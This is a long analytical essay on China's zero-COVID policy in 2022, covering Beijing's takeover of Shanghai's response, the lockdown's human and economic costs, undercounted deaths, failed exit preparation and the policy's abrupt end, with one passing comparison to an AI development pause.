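Also on 17 March, Xi told the Politburo Standing Committee that officials should seek "the maximal prevention and control effect with the lowest possible cost". New national guidance then advised against indiscriminately testing entire cities. The discussions between Shanghai's leaders and Xi are secret, but Yang infers from Xi's control over COVID policy that the city's leaders had probably presented a citywide lockdown as one option, and that Xi most likely approved the milder course they took.

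Xi's instruction suited officials who believed they could eliminate the virus at low cost, but it gave no guidance on which goal to sacrifice if Shanghai couldn't achieve both. The day after the meeting, Wu Fan, a former head of the city's disease control centre who often spoke for the city's experts, said Shanghai could not lock down because it was too important to the national economy. The director of the city's health commission added that the extra testing would not involve mandatory confinement.

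The denials became firmer as case numbers rose. By 22 March the city was finding more than a thousand infections a day. On 23 March the police said they were investigating two people for posting that Shanghai would lock down. The next day China Daily ran the headline "Shanghai Has No Plans For City Lockdown". On the morning of 26 March, Wu Fan again said that the city was too important to China and the world to close.

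Infected travellers from Shanghai carried the virus to dozens of cities in neighbouring Jiangsu and Zhejiang, and the two provinces reported these cases to Beijing. Li Huanlong, an epidemiologist on Zhejiang's expert team, said that Shanghai's middle way did too little to stop people moving around and could only slow the epidemic. Cities in the region imposed their own strict controls, which began to disrupt Shanghai's trade with the rest of the country.

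Shanghai's neighbours had reason to complain, because zero-COVID depended on every province keeping to it. A province that let some infections through also spread them to others. Shanghai benefited from staying open, while other cities faced some of the resulting testing and closures.

### Beijing takes over

Two other outbreaks, in Jilin province and Hong Kong, made the national leadership more anxious. Vice Premier Sun Chunlan had gone to Jilin to direct the response. Hong Kong had contained the virus for two years but was recording more than 60,000 cases a day in early March. Its death rate became the highest in the world because many of its elderly people were unvaccinated.

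Vaccination coverage was also low among older people in Shanghai. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2022), less than two-thirds of the city's residents over 60 had received two doses and less than 40 percent had received a booster.

On the evening of 27 March, Shanghai announced that it would close one half at a time for testing. The area east of the Huangpu River would close from 28 March to 1 April, and the west from 1 to 5 April. The city later disclosed that it had acted "under the guidance of the National Expert Group". Wu Fan, who had ruled out a lockdown the day before, had to explain the closure to the press. A person familiar with the city's health policy told Yang that she also had to make an internal self-criticism for her earlier statements.

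The Politburo met on 28 March and published almost nothing about it. On the evening of 30 March, Li Qiang addressed officials from every subdistrict by video. He admitted "inadequacies" in Shanghai's work and announced "static management" of the whole city. The eastern half, which was expected to reopen on 1 April, stayed closed.

Sun Chunlan arrived in Shanghai from Jilin on the morning of 2 April. She told the city to pursue dynamic clearing "without hesitating or wavering", and within hours she had made it change how it organized testing. Yang compares Shanghai's position under her to receivership. Between March and mid-May, more than 37,000 people in 22 medical teams came to the city from other provinces and the armed forces, including over 14,000 from Jiangsu. The total was not far below the number of medical workers sent to Hubei in 2020. In Wuhan the main task had been treating patients,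 but in Shanghai even many of the city's own hospital staff spent their time taking swabs.

Yang has only circumstantial evidence of Xi's personal role, based on the timing of meetings and on phrases in the city's announcements that resemble Xi's way of speaking. But there is little doubt that Beijing overrode Shanghai, China's richest city, and reversed its policy in about four days. The city's Party secretary sat on the Politburo and had once been a top aide to Xi. Even a local government with money, expertise and political connections could not keep a milder version of the policy once the top leadership wanted the strict one.

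In early May, the Standing Committee publicly criticized inadequate understanding and preparation in Shanghai, although Xi had probably approved the city's course. In October, the Party still made Li Qiang, Shanghai's Party secretary, its second-ranking leader. Because Li was so close to Xi, a huge outbreak did not end his career as it could have ended a district official's.

### Two months at home

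The authorities had promised on 27 March that food would be plentiful and reasonably priced. Many people had not stocked up, because officials had denied for weeks that a lockdown was coming and then announced one that was meant to last four days. The lockdown also stopped much of the delivery system. Infectious disease experts said at a meeting on 8 April, according to leaked minutes, that most families would probably not starve but had little food to spare. Neighbours bartered and placed bulk orders together. The government's approved suppliers often delivered poor-quality food, and middlemen profited from the shortages.

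People also had trouble getting medical care. A sick person needed permission to leave home, a vehicle, and a hospital willing to admit them, and some could not get all three. Volunteers compiled a list of more than 200 people who died at least partly because they could not get treatment. These cases weaken a common argument for lockdowns, that they keep hospitals free for other patients.

Several of Shanghai's leading doctors, including Zhang Wenhong, wanted some infected people to isolate at home. Sun Chunlan insisted on central quarantine for everyone who tested positive, their close contacts and the contacts of those contacts. The city soon ran out of suitable places. Officials separated children from their parents, and people feared that a false positive would send them to a crowded hall where they would catch the virus. Yang writes that many residents came to fear quarantine instead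 of the disease.

The residents' committees had to carry out these orders with very few staff. They arranged tests and food, answered calls from people who needed medicine, and persuaded infected residents to leave for quarantine. Residents recorded some of these calls, and the committee staff were plainly distressed that they couldn't help. New orders kept arriving and often contradicted earlier ones. Some local officials published their resignation letters, including the Party secretary of one residential area, who did so on 7 April. Officials in the city and district health departments also broke down under the strain.

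By early May, cases had fallen sharply, but the authorities still wanted to reach zero. On 6 May, the day after a Standing Committee meeting, Shanghai began what officials treated as a final offensive. Neighbourhood leaders signed "military orders" that committed them to targets for the number of positive cases. An order from one town in Pudong told staff not to be afraid of offending relatives and friends. After a single positive test, officials could send everyone in an apartment building to quarantine and then soak their homes in disinfectant. In some suburbs, enforcers locked infected people in from the outside.

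Residents resisted more openly than before. They filmed the removals, and residents of some buildings agreed to keep anyone who tested positive at home out of the official testing queue, which was a serious problem for a policy that depended on finding every case. Legal scholars challenged the forced quarantines and disinfection, and the city cut back the disinfection.

The lockdown achieved its aim. Zhu and colleagues find that reported cases peaked on 13 April and that the reproduction number fell below one on 18 April, two weeks after the citywide lockdown began. The city had almost no new cases by the end of May and reopened on 1 June. The party-state could still suppress Omicron in a city of 25 million, but doing so took two months and help from many other provinces, and a single infected traveller could start another outbreak.

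### The official death count

Shanghai officially recorded 627,115 infections and 588 deaths by 30 June (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2022, *Estimation of disease burden and clinical severity of COVID-19 caused by Omicron*). Yang gives 595 deaths. By either count, fewer than one in a thousand recorded infections were fatal.

The timing of the reported deaths is suspicious. Bloomberg's *Shanghai reports first 3 deaths of current COVID wave as questions mount* (2022) says the city announced its first three deaths on 18 April, all unvaccinated people aged between 89 and 91. If Zhu and colleagues' model is right, about 100,000 people had caught the virus by 28 March. At the death rate implied by the city's own final figures, roughly 90 of them would have died. Some would have died after 18 April, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them did.

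The Associated Press (2022) found that officials used a much narrower definition of a COVID death than most countries, which count any death the disease contributed to. Lu Muying, aged 99, tested positive in late March and died in a government quarantine facility on 1 April, but the Associated Press reports that the city did not count hers as a COVID death. Yang adds that the virus hit nursing homes hard in March and that few of the deaths there were included in the statistics. Reports from crematoriums also pointed to a rise in deaths.

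The size of the undercount is harder to estimate. The epidemiologist Ben Cowling told VICE that no intervention could make the disease so much less severe. The article compares Shanghai with Singapore, where about one in 250 people with a recorded infection had died. But Shanghai tested everyone repeatedly and so found many mild infections that Singapore would have missed, which lowers Shanghai's death rate per recorded infection even if every death is counted.

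Hong Kong is a somewhat fairer comparison. It had 9,188 deaths by the end of June, and Wang and colleagues cite a model estimate of 4.5 million infections, including unreported ones, which implies a death rate of about 0.2 percent. At this rate, Shanghai would have had roughly 1,300 deaths among its reported infections, or 1,800 among the larger number that Zhu and colleagues estimate. The comparison is crude because Hong Kong's hospitals were overwhelmed and Shanghai's weren't, but it suggests that Shanghai's true toll may have been two or three times the official one, though probably not ten times.

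Even a toll of 1,800 would be low for a city of Shanghai's size. At Hong Kong's per-capita COVID death rate, about 31,000 people in Shanghai would have died. Officials therefore had a real success to point to, even if they manipulated the figures. Neither the official toll nor these estimates include people who died because the lockdown kept them from getting medical care.

### Walls in place of tracing

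Zhang and Xu ask how Chinese cities could sustain such lockdowns for so long and then abandon them so quickly. They don't think repression from the top is enough to explain both. Their explanation starts with contact tracing, which had kept lockdowns rare in 2020 and 2021. Tracing the newer variants took more staff and better technology than local governments had. A general lockdown was also demanding, because the government had to test everyone repeatedly and bring them food.

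Cities managed to enforce lockdowns, they argue, because most urban residents already lived in gated compounds. Guards could confine thousands of people by closing a few gates. Each compound also had a property management company, volunteers who knew their neighbours, and often a homeowners' association. These groups could organize tests and groceries, which left police and health officials free for emergencies.

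The compounds also blurred responsibility. Shanghai never formally gave property companies the power to police residents, but it punished those who disobeyed them. If something went wrong, the city could blame the company. Zhang and Xu argue that this backfired in late 2022, when residents across the country turned against lockdowns and circulated a guide explaining that the people at the gate had no legal authority to keep them in.

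Much of Yang's account supports this. Shanghai could confine people to their homes much faster than Wuhan had, and its thinly staffed committees relied on property staff, homeowners' associations and volunteers. The end of the lockdown best supports the point about blame. The city told official media not to speak of a "reopening", because it had never formally declared a lockdown. It also tried to present the harshest measures as decisions that residents' committees had made under their powers of self-government, so the committees had to answer for orders they had followed for two months.

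But the compounds explain less than Zhang and Xu suggest. Closing the gates kept residents in, but they still needed food and hospital care, and infected people could still pass the virus to their families. To bring cases down, Shanghai also needed thousands of outside personnel, repeated testing of the whole city and a vast number of quarantine beds. Nor do the compounds explain the choice of policy. Shanghai had the same walls in mid-March, when its leaders were using tracing, and they confined the whole city only after Beijing intervened.

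Shanghai also gives only partial support to the claim that overreliance on compounds undermined the policy. Residents questioned the legal basis of the measures imposed on them and won a concession on disinfection, but they did not end the lockdown, which lasted until cases were nearly gone. Yang puts more weight on the economic damage and on what policymakers concluded from it, that they should avoid another lockdown on that scale.

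Zhang and Xu's main point still holds. As in Ruili, the harshness of the lockdown was partly a sign of weak capacity. Officials sealed Shanghai after they had lost track of the virus, and they could do so because most of the housing was already walled for other reasons. The same state might do much worse against something it has to find first and can't contain with walls.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

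Two weeks after Shanghai reopened, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, gave people a new reason to distrust the controls. In April 2022, customers of several rural banks in the province had found they could not withdraw their money. The banks blamed a system upgrade, but the police were already investigating their owner. Depositors protested in Zhengzhou in late May and planned to come back.

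In mid-June, many of them found that their health codes had turned red. Some had reached Zhengzhou by train and could not leave the station because their codes turned red when they scanned them at the exit. Thornton (2023) reports that 1,317 depositors received red codes, including people from as far away as Shandong and Liaoning. They had no medical reason for a red code. Several thousand depositors still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch about five weeks after the first protest, and police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

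The abuse required no new technology, because local governments had always been able to change the rules that produced the colours. But the reaction was unusually strong. People online called the code a "good citizen certificate". Hu Xijin, a nationalist commentator who usually defended the government, warned that such misuse could damage the legitimacy of its COVID policy. Ten days later, the city's discipline inspectors removed the deputy secretary of the committee that oversees the police and courts, and four other officials were demoted or otherwise punished.

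The punishments suggest that higher officials saw the danger to the codes, a tool they still needed. But local governments kept the power to change the codes, so people had to trust future officials to be more careful.

How much trust the government lost is hard to measure. Thornton argues that opinion of the code, favourable in a 2020 survey, had shifted by early 2023 after Zhengzhou, data leaks and other abuses, but she has no later survey to compare with the first. The code also became less reliable for the guards who checked it, because after June 2022 a person with a red code might have had savings in one of the banks involved rather than a possible infection.

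## Summer and autumn 2022: mounting costs and no prepared exit

By the time Shanghai reopened on 1 June 2022, China's leaders had shown that they could still suppress Omicron, and they had to decide whether to do it again in the next city. In 2021 that choice had been easy because locking down Ruili or Yangzhou barely affected the national economy. By the summer of 2022, the economic cost was visible in national statistics. The leaders still kept the policy for another six months and did little in that time to prepare the country to live without it.

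### Growth below target

The government had set an economic growth target of around 5.5 percent for 2022, but the National Bureau of Statistics later reported growth of 3 percent, the lowest since the 1970s apart from 2020. Growth was weakest in the second quarter, when Shanghai's output was 13.7 percent lower than a year earlier and the bureau's first estimate of national growth was 0.4 percent.

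The leaders had seen the economic danger early. In the second week of April, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Here’s How China’s Lockdowns Are Rippling Through Economy* (2022), Premier Li Keqiang told local authorities to "add a sense of urgency" to their economic work. The same week, Xi said that epidemic control "cannot be relaxed". Officials had lost their posts over outbreaks, so a mayor who heard both messages would have had little doubt that epidemic control came first.

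Urban unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 reached 19.9 percent in July 2022. This is weaker evidence against zero-COVID than it looks, because the government had also recently cracked down on private tutoring and internet companies, which employed many young graduates. Youth unemployment was even higher, at 21.3 percent, in June 2023, half a year after the policy ended.

Zero-COVID caused only part of the growth shortfall. China's property market was already in a slump when Omicron arrived, and nearly 70 percent of Chinese household wealth is in property, according to HKUST's *China’s zero-Covid policy, botched reopening will puzzle historians for years to come*, a commentary by the public policy scholar Donald Low. Families whose flats lost value would have spent less even without lockdowns. To separate the two causes, researchers had to compare places under restrictions with places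 without them.

### Measuring the loss with trucks and night lights

*The Economic Cost of Locking down like China* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used GPS records from 1.8 million long-haul trucks, about a fifth of the country's total, to measure how lockdowns between April 2020 and January 2022 affected truck traffic. It compared traffic on routes where one of the two cities was locked down with traffic in the same month on routes where neither was, adjusting for each route's usual traffic and trend.

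Such comparisons often fail because people stay at home during an epidemic whether or not the government tells them to. That was a minor problem here because Chinese cities locked down while their outbreaks were still very small. Even the cities with the three most severe outbreaks had averaged only 111 cases when they locked down. Chen and colleagues found that a month of full lockdown reduced a city's truck traffic by 54 percent, after accounting for case numbers. In their model of trade between cities, the city's real income falls by the same proportion. Traffic recovered soon after a lockdown ended, so any one lockdown seems to have done little lasting damage, at least to freight.

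Michael Song, one of the researchers, used the model to estimate that a month's lockdown in Shanghai would lower China's GDP for that month by 2.5 to 3 percent, according to the South China Morning Post's *A month of lockdown in Shanghai to reduce China GDP*. Two months of lockdown would therefore lower the year's GDP by 0.4 to 0.5 percent. Growth missed the target by 2.5 percentage points, so on this estimate the Shanghai lockdown accounts for at most a fifth of the gap.

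The rest of zero-COVID's cost came from restrictions in many other places. That spring, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal reported that truck traffic had dropped 40 percent across China since mid-March, and to about 15 percent of its normal level around Shanghai. She explained in the South China Morning Post's *China’s Covid-19 lockdowns wreak logistics havoc and slow global supply chains* that companies could find fewer and fewer drivers who had not recently passed through a place with cases. A driver who had been near an outbreak was a risk to every city on his route, including those with no cases.

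The truck data end before Omicron arrived and don't capture milder restrictions well. *Crises and Socio-Economic Development*, a doctoral dissertation (Gong 2024), covers both the Omicron period and milder restrictions. It uses the State Council's daily list of communities at medium or high risk to track 2,853 counties from April 2021 to December 2022, and compares places on and off the list by traffic, air pollution (a sign of factory activity) and the brightness of their lights at night.

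Places on the list lost about 30 percent of their traffic with other cities in both 2021 and 2022. The policy had a negligible effect on pollution and night lights in 2021, but in 2022 it reduced night lights by 7.7 percent and fine-particle pollution by 1.2 percent. Controls also lasted longer in 2022, because clearing an outbreak took about 50 days, compared with 21 the year before. By the end of 2022, about 1,700 counties had been on the list.

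Gong calculates from these results that zero-COVID cost China about 3.9 percent of its GDP in 2022, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. It is probably too high. The economy grew by 3 percent that year, so the figure implies growth of about 7 percent without the policy, during a property slump and when the government was hoping for only 5.5 percent. A more cautious estimate is 1 to 4 percent of a year's output.

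Even the low end of this range is more than a trillion yuan. The range is a gross cost, so it does not subtract the work that millions of people would have missed in a large Omicron wave.

### Who paid

Workers and business owners lost most of this income. Provinces and cities paid most of the government's direct costs. In the spring of 2022, central officials told large cities to set up testing sites within a 15-minute walk of every resident. Many cities began to require a test from the previous 48 or 72 hours to use public transport or enter offices. The national health insurance agency said that local governments would have to pay for routine testing.

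In early 2023 several provinces published their 2022 spending on epidemic control. Guangdong reported 71.1 billion yuan (about 560 yuan per resident), Zhejiang 43.5 billion (about 660) and Beijing nearly 30 billion (about 1,400). The provinces may not have counted the same things, so the differences between their figures mean little.

From June 2022 the insurance agency capped the price of a pooled test at 3.5 yuan per person. In a pooled test, a laboratory mixes several people's swabs and tests them together. At the capped price, testing every 48 hours would cost about 639 yuan per person a year, or 6.4 billion yuan for a city of 10 million.

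Nanjing, with about 9.5 million people, is close to this size. The tests would have taken about 4 percent of its 2022 general budget revenue of about 156 billion yuan. A city with the same population and half the revenue would have spent about 8 percent. At the 8 yuan that laboratories could charge before June, the bill would have been 14.6 billion yuan, or more than 9 percent of Nanjing's revenue.

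These sums leave out quarantine hotels, community staff and residents' time. If each test took 15 minutes, a resident would spend about 45 hours a year being tested.

A rich city could afford this for a year or two, but local governments were also losing income from land sales. They raise a large part of their money by selling land-use rights to property developers, and in 2022 income from these sales fell by 23 percent, or about 2 trillion yuan. The three provincial-level governments above together spent about 145 billion yuan on epidemic control. The property slump therefore hurt local finances far more than testing did, but it left officials with less money for testing and everything else.

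The policy was also easier to prolong because the leaders in Beijing, who decided how long it would last, did not have to pay for each additional round of testing. They could see the growth figures, but mayors had to find the money and had no safe way to object.

### Too few vaccinated grandparents

Omicron was much less dangerous to a vaccinated person than the original virus had been to an unvaccinated one, so a country that prepared could greatly reduce the harm of letting it spread. *Feasible intervention combinations for achieving a safe exit of the Zero-COVID policy* lists the main preparations: vaccinating the oldest people, stockpiling antiviral drugs and adding temporary hospital capacity.

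By April 2022, 91 percent of people in China aged three or older had completed a first course of vaccination, but coverage was lowest among older people, who most needed it. About 80 percent of people over 60 had completed a first course, compared with 86 percent of children aged 3 to 11, who were in very little danger from the virus. The National Health Commission reported in March that only about half of people over 80 had completed a first course and a fifth had had a booster. By November these shares had risen to about two thirds and 40 percent.

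The government had vaccinated working-age adults first, partly because the vaccine trials included few old people. Many of the elderly then saw no reason to hurry, because zero-COVID had made them very unlikely to catch the virus and even a small fear of side effects could outweigh the benefit. Low thinks propaganda that the state would keep the virus out may also have put some of them off.

China also relied on its own vaccines, most of which used inactivated virus. According to *Excess mortality in Mainland China*, two doses of CoronaVac, one of these vaccines, had been about 55 percent effective at preventing death in people over 80 even before Omicron. The German company BioNTech had an mRNA vaccine that its Chinese partner supplied to Hong Kong, but regulators never approved it for general use on the mainland. Mark and Schuman report that Beijing hoped to develop its own mRNA vaccine.

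China's failure to give old people its own vaccines probably led to more deaths than its refusal of foreign ones, since three doses of the Chinese vaccines protected people in Hong Kong well against severe illness. Critics often call the refusal the central mistake, and it probably led to deaths too.

China had the means to vaccinate its older people. In Shandong, 89 percent of people over 60 had completed a first course by late March 2022 and 72 percent had had a booster, far higher shares than in Shanghai, which is much richer. Across the country, about 52 million people over 60 still needed a first course. Giving each of them two doses would have taken three weeks of injections at 5 million doses a day, the same as the number of swabs a city of 10 million takes each day when it tests everyone every 48 hours.

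Swabbing people is easier to organize than vaccinating them, because a nervous 85-year-old may need a doctor's advice before a vaccination. Officials were also more reluctant to make vaccination compulsory. In July 2022, Beijing's city government announced that visitors to cinemas, gyms and other crowded places would have to be vaccinated, but it dropped the plan within days after a public outcry. The same authorities routinely confined people to their homes over a single case. Officials could be punished for an outbreak, so they had a reason to impose lockdowns that annoyed residents, but they gained nothing from an unpopular vaccine mandate.

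Hospitals were the other weak point. Mark and Schuman report that China had 4.4 intensive care beds per 100,000 people, compared with 25.8 in the United States and 33.9 in Germany, and 2.7 nurses per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 11.5 in advanced economies. New intensive care units need nurses who take years to train, but cities could have begun retraining ordinary ward staff. Instead, they sent many of those staff out to take swabs.

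### A forecast of 1.55 million deaths

On 10 May 2022, while Shanghai was still under lockdown, a team based mainly at the city's Fudan University published *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2022), which estimated what would happen if China let Omicron spread. Their model divides the population into 14 age groups and moves people between states such as susceptible, infected, in hospital and recovered. The simulation starts with 20 infected people on 1 March 2022 and runs for six months.

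They took the speed of spread from the first week of Shanghai's outbreak, when each infected person infected about 3.4 others. They based the risk of dying on unvaccinated people in Hong Kong's Omicron wave. Hong Kong had reported only 1.18 million of an estimated 4.5 million infections, so they scaled its death rates down to account for the unreported ones.

The model projected 112 million people with symptoms and about 1.55 million deaths, or 1.1 deaths for every 1,000 people in China. At the peak, a million patients would need intensive care, but the country had 64,000 intensive care beds. The shortage would last about 44 days. There would be enough ordinary hospital beds.

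Three quarters of the deaths would be among unvaccinated people over 60. That is about 1.16 million deaths in a group of roughly 52 million, or one person in 45.

Cai and colleagues then tested each preparation separately. The table applies the reductions they found to the 1.55 million deaths.

| Preparation | Reduction in deaths | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Closing all schools and workplaces | 22% | 1.2 million |
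| Treating half of people with symptoms with a drug that is 80% effective | 40% | 930,000 |
| Restrictions that hold the reproduction number at 2 | 49% | 800,000 |
| Vaccinating everyone over 60 who was still unvaccinated | 61% | 610,000 |
| Treating everyone with symptoms with a drug that is 89% effective | 89% | 170,000 |

The figures for closures and restrictions overstate their benefit, because these measures partly worked by delaying deaths past the end of the six-month simulation. No health system could achieve the result in the last row, which would require giving more than 100 million people a drug soon after they fell ill. Changing the type of booster mattered much less. Using a protein-based booster instead of another inactivated dose made little difference in the main scenario and prevented 8 percent of deaths in a more pessimistic one.

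None of these steps alone was enough to bring deaths down to the 88,000 or so that influenza causes in China in a year. But if 97 percent of the elderly were vaccinated and at least half of the people with symptoms received antivirals, deaths would be comparable to that level and intensive care might not run out of beds. By the model's numbers, this would have required about 50 million courses of antivirals and a vaccination drive among the elderly like the one Shandong had already carried out.

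The forecast was uncertain, and its main simplifications made it too low. The model kept the death rate constant even when intensive care was 15 times over capacity. It also set booster uptake at 90 percent of the people due for one. If Omicron evaded the vaccines more than expected, deaths would be 50 percent higher, or about 2.3 million. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* later estimated that there were 1.87 million excess deaths in the first two months after the policy ended.

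The same paper showed how China could leave zero-COVID with a small fraction of the 1.55 million projected deaths that supporters of the policy could cite as a reason to carry on. Most of what it recommended could have been done, or at least well advanced, by the winter.

### Why nobody prepared the exit

The leaders did not open up in the spring of 2022 because they feared the death toll, and that fear was reasonable. They had just watched the deaths in Hong Kong, and like Hong Kong, the mainland had many unvaccinated old people, tens of millions of them. Even a well-prepared exit would have caused many deaths. Lo and Tiberghien note in Asia Times that Singapore's COVID deaths rose from 147 to 300 per million between January and early November 2022, although 79 percent of its people had had a booster, mostly of an mRNA vaccine. The same per-capita increase in China would have meant about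 215,000 deaths, some forty times the official toll up to then.

But fear of a high death toll explains why the leaders delayed opening much better than it explains why they prepared so little, because that fear was also the best reason to prepare. If Hong Kong's outbreak had frightened them into planning an exit, they would have made vaccinating the elderly the priority of the summer. Booster coverage among people over 80 doubled between March and November, so the warning had some effect, but 60 percent of them still had no booster when winter came.

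Another explanation is that Xi had identified himself with the policy. The public record gives this some support. In his New Year's address for 2021, which Mark and Schuman quote, he called the fight against the virus an epic. On 5 May 2022 the Politburo Standing Committee, which he chairs, promised to struggle against words and acts that distorted, doubted or denied the policy. After that, an official who proposed a date for ending zero-COVID would have taken a serious risk.

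Xi's own thinking is unknown. He may have believed that China could hold out until a better vaccine or a milder variant arrived. At the end of June the government halved the quarantine for travellers from abroad and for close contacts, which shows some flexibility on his part about how to reach zero, but not about the goal.

The Party Congress, which meets every five years to choose the leadership, was due in October and was expected to give Xi a third term. A wave of deaths just before it would have been embarrassing. Lo and Tiberghien argue that officials competing for posts also treated strict controls as proof of their performance. In line with this argument, Gong finds that the number of counties with risk areas rose steeply from July, although cases did not surge until after October. But the government had changed its definition of risk areas at the end of June, which may account for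 part of the rise.

The Congress probably explains why a change of course in the late summer was so unlikely. It explains the lack of preparation less convincingly, because it did not prevent nurses from vaccinating people in their eighties. If the leaders had planned all along to open after the Congress, they had even more reason to prepare before it. Lo and Tiberghien also saw few major changes in practice in the weeks after it closed, despite new guidance in November.

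Censorship removed some of the pressure to plan an exit. In April 2022 Zhong Nanshan, the specialist who had told the country in January 2020 that the virus was spreading between people, co-wrote an article on how China might reopen. A Chinese version soon disappeared from the internet. On 10 May the head of the World Health Organization said he did not think zero-COVID was sustainable, and Chinese social media platforms removed his remarks.

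The leaders very likely knew the risks, since scientists at a leading state university had calculated them and published the results. Censorship prevented a public discussion in which families could have learned why elderly relatives needed a third dose soon, and hospitals and cities could have asked when to expect a wave. Low suspects that no major part of the administration had the means, or even the permission, to prepare for living with the virus. He infers this mainly from how unready the country turned out to be, so he can't show whether anyone ordered officials not to prepare. They may have held back without such an order, since asking for money to treat a wave of patients meant admitting that the policy might fail.

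Other countries that had eliminated the virus handled the exit differently. *Early or Late* (Wang 2024), a master's thesis, compares China with Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand. Australia began its transition in July 2021 and New Zealand in October 2021, and each took about a year to remove its restrictions while it vaccinated people and strengthened its hospitals. China took less than a month. Wang attributes the difference to the source of each government's legitimacy, and argues that experts had less room to plan for the policy's end where it had become a matter of values, as in China.

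Like China, Vietnam is a one-party state that had taken pride in its record against the virus, but it gave up zero-COVID in the late summer of 2021, when Delta overwhelmed its controls. One-party rule therefore doesn't by itself force leaders to cling to such a policy. China's controls held for more than a year longer. Its greater state capacity let its leaders put off the decision to abandon zero-COVID, and each outbreak they suppressed made preparing for an exit seem less urgent.

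The most plausible account combines several of these causes. Fear of the toll kept the leaders from opening, and the approaching Congress made them even less willing to take a risk. Xi's commitment and the censorship made it dangerous for anyone below them to plan for a different policy. Daily testing and quarantine used up the staff and money needed to prepare for one.

Zero-COVID gave China more than a year in which it had effective vaccines and few infections. During that year, the government rewarded officials for keeping the virus out and gave them very little reason to prepare for when it got in. This matters for an AI development pause because many of its supporters want it to provide time for research on making advanced AI safe.

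## November and December 2022: why the policy ended when it did

The Party Congress, which gave Xi Jinping a third term, ended on 22 October 2022. Local officials no longer had to prevent an embarrassing outbreak during the meeting, and many people hoped that the controls would now ease. Xi had given no hint of this, telling the Congress that the "all-out people's war" against the virus had achieved "significant positive results". His government dropped the policy less than seven weeks after the Congress ended.

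*The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei 2023) averages the National Health Commission's daily case counts. The table shows these averages beside the main events.

| Dates in 2022 | Reported cases, daily average | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 15–28 October | Falling | Party Congress, 16–22 October |
| 29 October–4 November | Twice the level of 22–28 October | Workers flee Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant |
| 5–19 November | Four times the level of 22–28 October | Twenty measures, 11 November; some cities loosen |
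| 20–26 November | Record daily count by 24 November | Cities tighten again; clashes at Foxconn, 22–23 November; Urumqi fire, 24 November; protests spread |
| 27 November–3 December | More than 4,000 | Protests continue; Sun Chunlan changes the official language, 30 November |
| 4–10 December | Unreliable once controls end | Ten measures, 7 December |

Pei's averages probably leave out infections without symptoms, because the government's full count was much higher, at 10,535 new local cases for 10 November (Michigan Public, 2022).

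### The twenty measures

The State Council's Joint Prevention and Control Mechanism published twenty measures on 11 November, the day after the Standing Committee approved them. The measures eased zero-COVID but kept its goal. Travellers from abroad would spend five days in central quarantine instead of seven, and still three at home, according to China CDC's *China announces optimization of COVID-19 rules*. They also needed only one negative test before flying, OSW notes, and the government stopped suspending air routes on which infected passengers had arrived.

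Inside China, close contacts of patients also spent five days in central quarantine instead of seven. People leaving high-risk areas could spend their seven days of isolation at home. Tracers no longer had to look for secondary contacts, and the government promised to punish officials who imposed arbitrary lockdowns.

Dropping secondary contacts saved tracers a lot of work. In Shanghai in mid-March, they had made up almost three quarters of the people tracers found. A city that stopped tracing them could keep up with a larger outbreak, but it would reach some infected people later.

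The government was easing its rules while cases were rising, and the National Health Commission warned that the epidemic would probably grow over the winter. Brussee and Drinhausen (2022), in *China bows to reality by relaxing Covid restrictions*, thought the authorities hoped milder rules would contain the virus as well as the old ones had. On 12 November Lei Haichao, a deputy director of the commission, denied that the measures loosened controls or meant "lying flat", the usual insult for officials who stopped trying (Science and Technology Daily, *China's Optimized Measures Against COVID-19*, 2022).

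Local governments had to guess how much they could now relax. Shijiazhuang, a city of 11 million people near Beijing, lifted many of its restrictions, and on 14 November a rumour spread that it would be a pilot site for reopening the country. Parents kept their children home from school, and residents stocked up on traditional medicines. Many were frightened when the controls eased because the official media had told them for almost three years how many people were dying abroad.

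As cases rose, the cities returned to mass testing and lockdowns. Shijiazhuang told residents to stay at home for another round of citywide testing. Zhengzhou confined people in eight districts for five days, Guangzhou locked down its Baiyun district, and Beijing sealed off some areas and turned an exhibition centre into a hospital. Thornton (2023), in *The A4 Movement*, blames mixed signals from the national leadership. No member of the Standing Committee had said in public that the policy was changing, and local officials remembered that colleagues had been punished for earlier outbreaks. She cites a Bloomberg count of more than 4,000 officials punished over 51 outbreaks by May 2022, about 80 per outbreak.

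### The clashes at Foxconn

Foxconn, a Taiwanese company, assembles iPhones at an enormous plant in Zhengzhou. In October it put the plant under "closed-loop" management, in which workers live and work on the site and may not leave. The system, which China had developed for the Winter Olympics that February, was supposed to let factories run during an outbreak. Some workers could not leave their dormitory rooms. At the end of the month, hundreds climbed the fences, and some walked up to 40 kilometres to their home towns.

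Foxconn then recruited replacements by promising bonuses. On the night of 22 November, workers fought with police and security guards after learning that the bonuses would come months later than they expected. They also complained that the company housed them with infected colleagues. Foxconn offered 10,000 yuan to anyone who would resign and go home.

Foxconn's founder, Terry Gou, had already written to the leaders in Beijing. According to Thornton, he warned that China could lose its place as the world's factory if zero-COVID continued. The letter is good evidence of what large employers wanted, but nobody outside the leadership knows how much weight Xi gave it. The events at the plant were probably more persuasive, because closed loops were the government's best way to keep factories running while suppressing the virus, and the loop at one of the country's most important exporters had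 failed.

### From the Urumqi fire to the blank-paper protests

On 24 November a fire broke out in a high-rise in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The building had been under lockdown for more than a hundred days. Officials reported ten deaths, but the Uyghur Times, which interviewed residents and neighbours, put the number at 44. Thornton writes that someone had welded the exit doors shut from the outside, but city officials denied that anyone had sealed the building. Videos showed water from the fire engines falling short of the flames, partly because quarantined residents' parked cars blocked the way. At a press conference the next day, officials blamed the victims' "weak self-defense and self-rescue skills".

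Other deaths had already caused anger. In September, a bus taking people to a quarantine site in Guizhou crashed at night, killing 27. In early November, a three-year-old boy in Lanzhou died of carbon monoxide poisoning after the controls delayed his treatment. The fire affected even more people because so many lived behind locked gates and could imagine being trapped.

Thornton thinks the protests spread because people across the country had lived under much the same restrictions. Chinese protests usually concern one employer, one housing development or one village, so people elsewhere have little reason to join. Zero-COVID gave factory workers, homeowners and students the same complaint at the same time.

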